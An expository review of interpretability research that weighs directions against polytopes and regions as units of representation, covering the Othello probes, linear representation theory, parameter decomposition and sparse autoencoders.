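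The argument from normalization also doesn't apply to every network. InceptionV1 has no LayerNorm. The version that Black and colleagues used has batch normalization, but after training this applies the same fixed rescaling to every image, so it doesn't cancel differences in scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, including the largest, GPT-2 XL, so nothing in those models resets the overall scale before each layer.

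### Boundaries through the origin

Sharkey also wrote that "polytopes will essentially be directions" if every boundary passes through the origin. Each polytope is then a cone that starts at the origin and extends to infinity, so stretching a vector never moves it into a different cone.

The polytopes of a ReLU network without biases are cones from the origin, and there are fewer of them than in a network with biases. For example, eight lines through the origin divide a plane into 16 cones, while eight lines that need not pass through the origin can divide it into as many as 37 pieces.

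But a cone contains many directions, and adding a feature can move the vector from one cone to another. For ReLU(a − b), the boundary is the line a = b. The vector (2, 0) is in the cone where the neuron is on, but adding (0, 3) gives (2, 3), where the neuron is off. A direction that lies in one cone on its own can therefore contribute to vectors in many cones.

Real networks also usually have biases, which help remove interference in the toy models of superposition. A bias moves the neuron's boundary away from the origin, so stretching a vector can move it across the boundary.

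### The cost of polytopes

For a ReLU network, the polytopes and their affine maps exactly describe what the network computes, but there are far too many of them to list. Sattelberg and colleagues report that the maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers. In experiments, trained networks have fewer, and the number grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. For an input with 1,000 dimensions, doubling the number of neurons would still multiply the number of polytopes by about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

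Many of these polytopes may be redundant. When Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine maps of some small networks, the networks kept much of their accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that groups of polytopes are the right units, but the researchers warned that their methods cannot yet be used to simplify networks.

Grouping also has the drawback that an activation vector belongs to only one cluster, whereas it can be a sum of many directions. If a layer encodes 20 features that can each be on or off independently, 20 directions are enough to describe it, but one might need a separate cluster for each combination, or about a million in total. "Duck on a sunny day" and "duck on a cloudy day" would be two clusters, and the method wouldn't identify the duck as what they have in common.

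Sharkey acknowledged this on the forum. A small region of activation space might have a single meaning at one level of description, but that meaning could combine several simpler features, which clustering would not separate. He suggested looking for directions among the spline codes instead, so that each feature would correspond to a set of neurons that switch on together. One might then be able to describe a code as a sum of these sets.

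Sharkey expected this to fail in many cases because the sets would interact. For example, suppose one feature alone gives the code 110 and another alone gives 011. Adding these digit by digit gives 121, which is not a valid code. The actual code for both features together might be 111, or 101 if they have opposite effects on the middle neuron and cancel there. He did not know how to get around this problem.

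Black and colleagues wrote in their own paper that they were "not sure" whether polytopes are worth giving up globally valid directions for. They said polytopes might add relatively little if networks mostly use linear representations. By 2025, Sharkey was working on a different method, which splits a network's parameters into parts instead of its activations. He described it that year in an interview on episode 41 of the podcast AXRP.

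## 2022 to 2026: testing regions against directions

Black and colleagues tested the polytope view in 2022 with three predictions about InceptionV1 and GPT-2. First, a direction with several meanings should pass through several regions that each have only one. Second, region boundaries should be denser between inputs that differ in meaning. Third, dense boundaries should mark the limits of the range of strengths within which a direction keeps its meaning. A successful prediction is evidence for regions over directions only if it would fail in a network where every feature has a fixed direction, and most of the results would also be unsurprising in such a network.

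### Clusters with one meaning

To look for regions with a single meaning, Black and colleagues collected activation vectors from a middle layer of InceptionV1 and from several layers of GPT-2. They grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clumps of points. They then examined the inputs in each cluster and found that most clusters had one meaning. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and GPT-2 had clusters for strings of DNA and, in later layers, for specific emotional states.

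They then did the same with spline codes, counting the digits in which two codes differ (1101 and 1011 differ in two). An early layer of GPT-2 had a cluster with both "http" and "https", and later layers had clusters for spans of time and for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers found this mildly surprising, because a code records whether each neuron is on but not how strongly it activates. But a long code still confines the activation vector to a small region, because each digit fixes which side of one boundary the vector is on.

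This result does little to distinguish the two views. If features are directions, nearby vectors have similar feature strengths, so their inputs should also have similar meanings. Black and colleagues themselves wrote that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations or codes should find clusters with one meaning.

The researchers then tested whether directions keep their meaning from one polytope to another. They clustered the spline codes from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, and separately used NMF on the layer's raw activations to find 64 directions. For each direction, they checked which clusters contained the activation vectors best aligned with it, regardless of the vectors' lengths. If the direction's meaning changed between polytopes, these vectors should have come from unrelated clusters. Instead, the directions seemed largely to have one meaning each, although the individual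 neurons still looked highly polysemantic. They found the same in InceptionV1. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all of a layer's polytopes, which their own argument had called into question.

That conclusion is also tentative, because the plots show only the vectors most similar to each direction and leave out the smallest clusters. Experiments in 2013 had already shown that the top few examples for a random direction can look coherent.

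Clustering allows only one active feature at a time. Black and colleagues partly defended it, arguing that if every combination of features interacts differently with the nonlinearities, then every combination behaves like a separate feature. But their NMF directions kept their meaning when they appeared alongside various other directions, which suggests that the combinations in these layers are not that different from one another.

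### Boundaries between classes

For the prediction about density, Black and colleagues compared pairs of images in InceptionV1. Images of different classes have activation vectors that are further apart, so one would expect more boundaries between them in any case. The researchers therefore divided the number of differing digits by the distance between the vectors:

density = differing digits / distance

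If two codes differ in 3,000 digits and the vectors are 50 units apart, for example, the density is 60.

In the trained network, but not the untrained one, the density was lower for two images of the same class than for two images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear (t = −14.7), and it grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues had expected it to grow because early layers respond to lines and curves, which can differ a lot between two pictures of dogs, while later layers respond to fur, faces and tails, which the pictures share.

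The untrained network is a good control because it shows that the pattern comes from training and not from the geometry that every ReLU network has. But the directions view, once it includes superposition, leads to the same expectation. In the toy models' example of three features at 120 degrees, the neuron for the first feature has its boundary at right angles to that feature's direction, which separates the first feature from the other two. ReLU can only remove interference if boundaries lie between the feature directions, and Black and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for the prediction. So the experiment is evidence that boundaries matter to what a network has learned, but not that directions are the wrong units.

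### Stretching activation vectors

The directions view does not specify how far an activation vector can be stretched. The best argument for polytopes would have been that dense polytope boundaries mark that limit. Black and colleagues multiplied the activation vectors of two images in an early layer, inception3a, by a range of factors and recorded the class scores and the density of boundaries along the way.

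The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. This happened in every direction the researchers tried, including random ones, so the boundaries seem to form a shell around the origin. Untrained networks had no peak. When the researchers stretched a vector beyond its normal length, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed. Dense boundaries therefore marked only the inner limit of a direction's normal range.

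A predicted class can change without any neuron switching on or off. Suppose the score for "cougar" within one polytope is h + 3 and the score for "cheetah" is 2h − 1, where h is the strength of the stretched vector. At h = 2, "cougar" leads 5 to 3, and at h = 10, "cheetah" leads 19 to 13. The prediction flips at h = 4, although the same affine map applies throughout. Black and colleagues suggested something similar, that long vectors can move far even when the map applied to them changes little.

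Because of this failure, we can't count boundaries to find the strength above which a direction loses its meaning. The claim that a direction means the same at every strength still fails, because the class changed. The shell also appears along random directions, so it provides little information about any particular feature.

### Stable regions in language models

Black and colleagues had suggested that the meaningful unit might be a group of neighbouring polytopes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found regions that fit this description in language models (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). A small change to an activation vector has little effect on the output inside such a region but a large effect at its edge.

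Their method moves step by step from one activation vector to another. For example, the two texts might be "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word. Let A and B be the residual stream's activation vectors at the last word, after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues replaced A with the mixture

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation vector had moved, as a share of its total movement at α = 1. If the remaining layers were linear, a quarter of the change in the input would produce a quarter of the change in the output, and the plot would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

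For the texts ending in "very" and "in", the curve for the small model Qwen2-0.5B was flat, jumped, and was then flat again. For two texts about a dusty book, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. The researchers took this to mean that the first two texts lie in different stable regions and the second two in the same one.

They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated snippets from English books on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Other model families behaved similarly, except Gemma.

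As the output of Qwen2-0.5B crossed the edge of a stable region, hundreds or thousands of neurons in its last layer typically changed sign. A stable region must therefore contain a great many polytopes. This supports grouping polytopes together, but it is evidence against treating each one as a unit of meaning.

It is less clear that the regions follow meaning. When Janiak and colleagues sorted the pairs of snippets by the steepest slope of their curves, the pairs with slopes below 1.2 always shared their last word or symbol, and the pairs with slopes above 10 never did. The snippets in one low-slope pair ended in "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", which share little besides "the". After only one layer, the activation vector probably still reflects mostly the word at its own position. The curves were also smoother, though they still had a clear jump, when the experiment started from the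 seventh layer of a slightly larger model.

The finding is a reason for caution when using directions, because a feature's strength and its effect need not be proportional. Adding a little of a direction may do nothing, while adding slightly more may change the output completely. This isn't evidence against features having directions, since the thresholds that suppress interference could also produce ranges where the output barely changes. The theory of computation in superposition motivated the earlier experiments on GPT-2 that Janiak and colleagues followed up.

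### Centroids

Another way to group polytopes is to compare what the network does in each of them. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) summarize a polytope's affine map by its centroid, the sum of the rows of the map's matrix. *GrokAlign* (2025) had used the same summary to study how networks change during training. For networks with smooth nonlinearities, the matrix of gradients at the input replaces the affine map's matrix, so the method also works on transformers.

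The network from the earlier example, which computes A + 2B from two inputs, has only one output. Its matrix therefore has a single row, and the centroids are

| Code | Output | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3p − q − 2 | (3, −1) |
| 10 | p + q − 2 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | 2p − 2q | (2, −2) |
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The inputs (3, 1) and (300, 1) have the same centroid because they lie in the same polytope. The centroids also contain information about the boundaries between polytopes. For example, subtracting the centroid (1, 1) from the centroid (3, −1) gives (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the line p = q that separates their polytopes.

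Walker and colleagues propose that features are directions in the space of centroids instead of the space of activations. They tested this on small networks that classify pictures of clothes tinted in ten colours. In some training sets the colour predicted the type of clothing, and in others it was random. They trained linear probes to predict the colour from either the activation vectors going into the network's final layers or the centroids of those layers. Probes on the activations recovered the colour even when it was useless for the task, while probes on the centroids recovered it only to the extent that it was relevant.

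This shows that a feature can have a direction in activation space without mattering much to the output. The result is partly true by construction, because centroids, unlike activation vectors, describe what the later layers do. Centroids may also miss features that the network uses in a purely linear way, since they vary only with features that change the local map. If some layers computed 3p + q for every input, every centroid would be (3, 1), and no probe could recover p from it, even though the output depends on p. Summing the rows can also cancel opposite effects on two outputs.

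Walker and colleagues also used centroids to find important neurons. Other researchers had intervened on each neuron in a layer of GPT-2 Large in turn and found one that makes the model predict "an" rather than "a". Walker and colleagues gave the model a text about picking fruit from an apple tree and measured how much each neuron in that layer affected the centroids near the text's last activation vector. The "an" neuron ranked at the 99.8th percentile. The layer has 5,120 neurons, so around ten scored at least as high, which means the method greatly narrows the search but doesn't identify the neuron by itself.

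Lee and colleagues list an earlier version of this work, a 2025 workshop paper on "centroid affinity", among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. That label seems too strong for the 2026 version, in which Walker and colleagues argue that separate directions in activation space are necessary but not sufficient for a ReLU network to treat two kinds of input as distinct features. They object that such directions may not affect the output, which is an objection about how the network uses a representation rather than how it forms one.

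### Replacing a layer with a few linear maps

A ReLU layer applies a different affine map in every polytope, but perhaps a small number of maps, switched on in various combinations, would be a good enough substitute. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, replaced one layer of a language model with such a mixture. For an activation vector x, its output is

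f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

Each term has a gate and a matrix UₜVₜ. The gate takes the dot product of x with a direction eₜ, subtracts a threshold bₜ, and applies a nonlinear function φ such as ReLU. The term is the matrix times x, scaled by the gate's value, so it is zero when the gate is closed. Training makes the sum of the terms approximate the original layer while keeping most gates closed.

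The usual alternative to a mixture is a transcoder, a very wide layer that also learns to imitate the original layer with few active units. Each unit can only add a fixed direction to the output. If a layer reverses the order of 100 numbers, but only in Spanish text, a transcoder would need about 100 units to imitate it, one for each number, while a mixture would need one gate for "Spanish" and one matrix. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice when their transcoders broke addition down into something like a lookup table, with separate units for facts such as "numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5".

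With the same number of active units, the smallest mixtures imitated the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The largest transcoders had about 10 million units. In another model, the researchers compared each replacement's gradients with those of the original layer to test whether the two responded to small changes in the same way. The mixtures' gradients matched considerably better, and the transcoders' gradients matched less well as the transcoders grew.

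The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures because it counts a whole matrix as one active unit. A matrix in these experiments can write to as many as 512 independent directions, while a transcoder unit writes to one, although both methods had the same total number of parameters. The matrices were also not easy to understand, despite their greater accuracy, because it was often clear when a gate opened, for instance on Spanish text or at full stops, but harder to say what its matrix did. Some matrices seemed redundant, such as a "France" matrix that turned a "France" feature into a "Paris" feature.

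Every gate in this scheme still reads a direction, and Lindsey and colleagues intend the matrices to connect features that another method has already found as directions. But they give up the idea that a list of directions can also compactly describe how a layer computes.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders and mixtures of linear maps replace a layer with a substitute built from different parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's actual weights, or to predict the effect of editing them. They split up the weights instead. Two developers of this approach, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, had worked on the polytope paper.

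The idea goes back to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of components that add up to it. Only a few components should be necessary for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, one component might hold the fact that the sky is blue, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Removing that component should change the network's output for texts about the colour of the sky but not for other texts.

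To find such components, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each one mattered for a given input, kept only the most important ones, and trained these to reproduce the network's output. They tested the method on three small networks for which they thought they knew the correct components. In the toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature, even though the features' directions overlapped. Another test network appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later raised doubts about a network of this kind, which makes that test harder to interpret.

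The method was expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, each belonging to one weight matrix and consisting of two vectors, u and v. Given an activation vector x, such a piece contributes

(v · x) u,

which means that it reads x along v and writes the result along u. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 2), the activation vector (3, 4) gives a reading of 5 and a contribution of (5, 10). For (0.8, −0.6) the reading is 0, so one can remove the piece without changing anything. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method also learns to predict which pieces matter for an input, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

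Two pieces may seem unnecessary only because they cancel each other. If one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. An explanation that leaves out both would miss a real part of the computation. The method therefore requires that removing the unnecessary pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same. The 2025 version checked this on random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and train the pieces to reduce that change.

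They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the units of transcoders, needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy under standard training, and were less prone to splitting one general feature into many narrow ones. In the attention layers, many pieces with a recognizable function were spread over several attention heads, the units that make up such a layer. They also edited some of the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts words for emotions in the way they intended.

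This work still uses directions, since each piece consists of a direction to read and a direction to write. But a direction now counts because the weights use it, rather than because it accounts for a lot of the variation in the activations. Even after the weights are split, a ReLU still acts on the sum of everything the active pieces write to a neuron, so the effect of one piece can depend on the others, just as the effect of one direction could.

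Model size remains the main obstacle. The 67-million-parameter model is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL, from 2019. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by splitting up only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaving the rest undivided. Using about 7% of the computation of the published decomposition, they extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages. In a twelve-layer model, they removed or rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other text.

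## 2023 to 2026: probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Some researchers looked for alternatives to directions, but most kept working with them, and from 2023 they found much better evidence that networks represent features as directions. One of the most discussed results came from a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. If a new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs change colour. One move can therefore change discs on the far side of the board, and the colours determine which moves are legal on the next turn.

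Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network was given each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a network did almost as well when one of the four possible opening moves was excluded from its training games.

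They then trained linear probes to read the board from the network's activation vectors. For each square, a probe had one direction each for black, white and empty, and it predicted the state whose direction gave the largest projection. These probes were right at most 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, reached 98%.

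Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probes to edit the network's activations. They adjusted an activation vector step by step until the probe's output changed to a disc of the other colour, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network seemed to use a feature it did not encode as a direction.

Neel Nanda then noticed that some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. The network predicts the moves of both players, so what matters at each step is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. The accuracies below are the lowest and highest across layers:

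| Probe | States | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The first linear probes failed because they were trained to read discs as black or white, and which colour counts as "mine" changes after every move. Suppose the network encodes a disc along one direction, with strength 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has strength 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, while a white disc has the opposite strengths, so the projection alone gives no information about colour. Adding a direction for whose turn it is doesn't help. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and no weighted sum can compute this, just as none can compute "exactly one of the two pixels is bright". A layer of ReLU neurons can, and in *Actually,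 Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probes had learned to do so.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy for "mine" and "yours", up to 99.5%, and finds that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to seven language model families, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also finds evidence that they learn the board.

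### A prediction, and its loophole

Researchers took the Othello result as a success for directions because the answer had been in doubt. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probes were doing their own computation on top of a linear representation. Nanda had also leaned towards a linear representation, but considered the successful edits moderate evidence against it. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, expected a nonlinear one. The linear representation hypothesis gave researchers a reason to keep looking for simpler features when the obvious ones failed, and they found them.

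The two sets of experiments also show how hard the hypothesis is to refute. They used identical activation vectors and differed only in the list of features. If "mine" and "yours" had also failed, a supporter of directions could have proposed a third list. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim has to name one feature, one model, one place in the model and one set of inputs. No counterexample can refute the claim that some features are directions, because that claim may not cover the feature in the counterexample.

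In this case, though, there is a reason to choose the labels "mine" and "yours". Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so the labels match how the network processes the game.

### Steering the network

A probe that reads the board accurately doesn't show that the network uses that information. The information can be a by-product of some other calculation, or a powerful probe can compute the board itself from simpler information. In the extreme case, it could extract the list of moves and replay the game. Linear probes can do much less of this, but they can still pick up a feature that merely correlates with the intended one.

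Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. It changes the activation vector x to

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction and α the size of the change. The network then continues its calculation from x′. Nanda and colleagues steered the Othello network by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the residual stream at each layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted moves that were wrongly included or left out.

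When they changed a disc's owner, adding a direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without steering to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the more complicated edits by Li and colleagues. When they erased a disc, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The same directions can therefore be used both to read the board and to change it, which is not guaranteed when directions overlap.

These experiments show that the network uses the board, but it may not always need all of it. In the second half of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are sometimes enough when few squares are empty. Steering still worked in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may combine several methods.

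### Three meanings of "linear"

Language models have no official list of features like the squares of a board, but their last step gives some theoretical reasons to expect directions. The model multiplies its final activation vector h by a vector g for each word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities:

P(word) is proportional to exp(h · g).

The odds between two words therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

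log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (g_queen − g_king).

If this product is 2, "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king".

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this formula to connect three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

- Pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way.
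- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a fixed vector to h changes the concept without changing others.

The first meaning implies the second. If all the male–female pairs differ along one direction, projecting h onto it gives the log odds for each pair, up to a scaling factor that depends on the pair. This direction can be better than a probe trained to detect gender. If French texts in the probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe might partly detect French, while a direction derived from word pairs would not.

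Steering usually requires a different vector from the one the word pairs give. Suppose the pairs give (1, 0) for gender and (0.71, 0.71) for French. Adding (1, 0) to h would make both female words and French words more likely. Adding (1, −1) would change only gender, because its dot product with the French direction is zero.

Park and colleagues remove this difference by changing how they measure angles. Training does not fix the angles between word vectors, just as it does not fix the directions in a network without ReLU, so they choose the angles to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular. Under the resulting measure, which they call the causal inner product, the same direction serves for reading and steering. They estimate the inner product from the covariance of the word vectors, which in practice means rescaling the space until the vocabulary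 is spread equally in all directions.

This freedom also means that a claim about linearity depends on which changes of coordinates one ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most of them from the BATS word pairs, on which GloVe had performed poorly. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. They also steered the model by adding the gender vector to its activations. After "Long live the", this made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

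Their finding that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling the space strengthens the effect.

### Why training might produce directions

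Park and colleagues describe what linear concepts would look like but don't explain why a model should have them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to softmax and to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

In their simplified model, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a text settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. If a text settles that a ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing h · (g_queen − g_king) without limit.

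Let v be the difference between the two word vectors. If the final activation vector is (1, 0) for texts that require a female word and (−1, 0) for texts that require a male one, the error is

exp(−v · (1, 0)) + exp(v · (−1, 0)) = 2 exp(−v₁),

where v₁ is the first entry of v. Gradient descent increases v₁ without limit and leaves the second entry alone. If "queen minus king" starts at (0.2, 0.5) and "woman minus man" at (0.1, −0.3), the first entries eventually dwarf the second ones, and both differences point along (1, 0). They become parallel because the same texts push on both. Jiang and colleagues prove this more generally, for a part of the training problem in which the activation vectors stay fixed.

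They also show that if the model learns the same odds for a concept in all texts that leave it open, the differences are parallel, apart from some dimensions that their proof has to ignore. This condition holds for independent concepts but is a strong assumption for real language. They looked to gradient descent for a second explanation because linear representations also emerged in simulations where the concepts depended on each other in random ways.

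Both theories cover only the last layer, because the softmax formula applies only to the activation vector just before the output. Probing and steering usually work best in middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on a 28-layer model in which both methods worked best at layer 15 for traits such as refusal and sycophancy, and similar results for sentiment and political views. They list this mismatch as an open problem. Nanda and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use directions because neurons in the next layer can easily read them. This is plausible, but nobody has developed it into a comparable proof.

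### Frequent facts and rare ones

Within one model, some relations look linear and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that whether a relation looks linear depends strongly on how often its facts appear in the training data.

They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each, they tried to replace much of the model's computation with a single affine map,

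o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the activation vector for "France" in a middle layer and o is the final activation vector from which the model predicts "Paris". They calculated W from the model's gradients on eight examples and took the average. As in the polytope argument, the gradients give the affine map that applies near one input. The test therefore asks whether roughly the same local map works for every country.

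To score each map, they used it to edit the activation vector for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, and counted how often this worked. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together in the training text. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). A relation's map succeeded over 90% of the time once the relation's pairs had occurred together in the training text an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Early in training, a relation that had already passed the threshold was very likely to have a good linear map.

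Linear maps worked well for countries and their largest cities but badly for companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work found some relations to be well learned but not linear, so the failures aren't only due to models not having learned the rarer facts. The result therefore counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, although the method may be worse at finding linear maps for rare facts, and a correlation doesn't show that frequency causes linearity. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps.

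### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and word pairs only find features that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions without labels. It takes an activation vector x, computes a strength fᵢ for each of its atoms, and rebuilds the vector from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each atom has a vector eᵢ for reading and a direction dᵢ for writing, and cᵢ and b are biases. In the standard version, training adjusts all of these to reduce

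|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the atoms, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. This loss turns the formula of the linear representation hypothesis into a training objective and adds the assumption from superposition that few features are active at once.

The sparsity penalty lets an autoencoder have more atoms than the layer has dimensions. When several lists of strengths would rebuild the same vector, the penalty favours the one with the smallest total, as in compressed sensing. But the autoencoder computes each atom's strength with only one weighted sum and a ReLU, so interference between atoms still causes errors in the strengths.

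Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million atoms on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Many atoms had recognizable meanings, including errors in code, flattery and gender bias. The best-known atom responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and to pictures of it.

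*Golden Gate Claude* describes this feature as a specific combination of neurons whose strength Anthropic could turn up or down. When researchers turned it up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge, and when they held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Nobody had chosen the direction in advance, and it worked for both reading and steering. However, the activations were far outside their normal range, where the experiments on InceptionV1 had shown that directions can lose their meaning.

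The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is named after the inputs that activate it most. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations are on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Similarly, the curve detectors' weak activations often came from images without a visible curve. Weak activations may be interference, but if they carry a different meaning, then what a direction represents depends on how strongly it is active.

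### Asking people

Researchers usually judge for themselves whether a direction is meaningful. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) instead tested this with people recruited online, comparing individual neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The analysis included the 392 of 481 recruits who passed the attention checks.

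Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first group. To find the directions, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated a neuron, used NMF to extract ten patterns from the layer's activations, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. They did this for 80 neurons in each network.

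| Experiment | Participants | Directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 133 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, matched images | 130 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched images | 129 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the experiments with matched images, both groups of nine showed similar kinds of object where possible. Otherwise, people could sometimes solve the task by noticing that one group contained monkeys, without recognizing what the neuron detected.

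People were 4.4 to 8.9 percentage points more accurate with directions than with neurons, and all three differences were statistically significant. In the comparison with the largest gap, accuracy was 85.1% for directions and 76.2% for neurons. If people guessed whenever they saw no pattern, they saw one in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons, which is a wider gap. The directions became easier to recognize in later layers, while the neurons showed no clear trend. The classifiers' outputs also depended on the directions at least as much as on the neurons.

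The study is better evidence for directions in general than for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead. They found NMF more stable and better suited to activations that are never negative. The study tested only strongly activating images and did not include random directions.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automatically scored directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 by the similarity of the five images that activated each one most. Directions through the centres of clusters of activation vectors scored higher than both neurons and directions from a small sparse autoencoder. The second comparison was an early sign that a simpler method could outperform a sparse autoencoder.

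### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known failures of sparse autoencoders. Some atoms never activate, some duplicate others, some general features split into narrower ones, and a new training run can produce different atoms.

Splitting can happen even if every feature in the network has its own direction. Suppose a model encodes "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. The word "short" always has both features. If the sparsity penalty is λ per unit of activation, an autoencoder with one atom for each feature incurs a penalty of 2λ on this word. If the second atom instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The atom for "starts with S" then stays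 off for "short", although the feature is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes failures of this kind. They result from the sparsity penalty, so they aren't evidence against representing features as directions.

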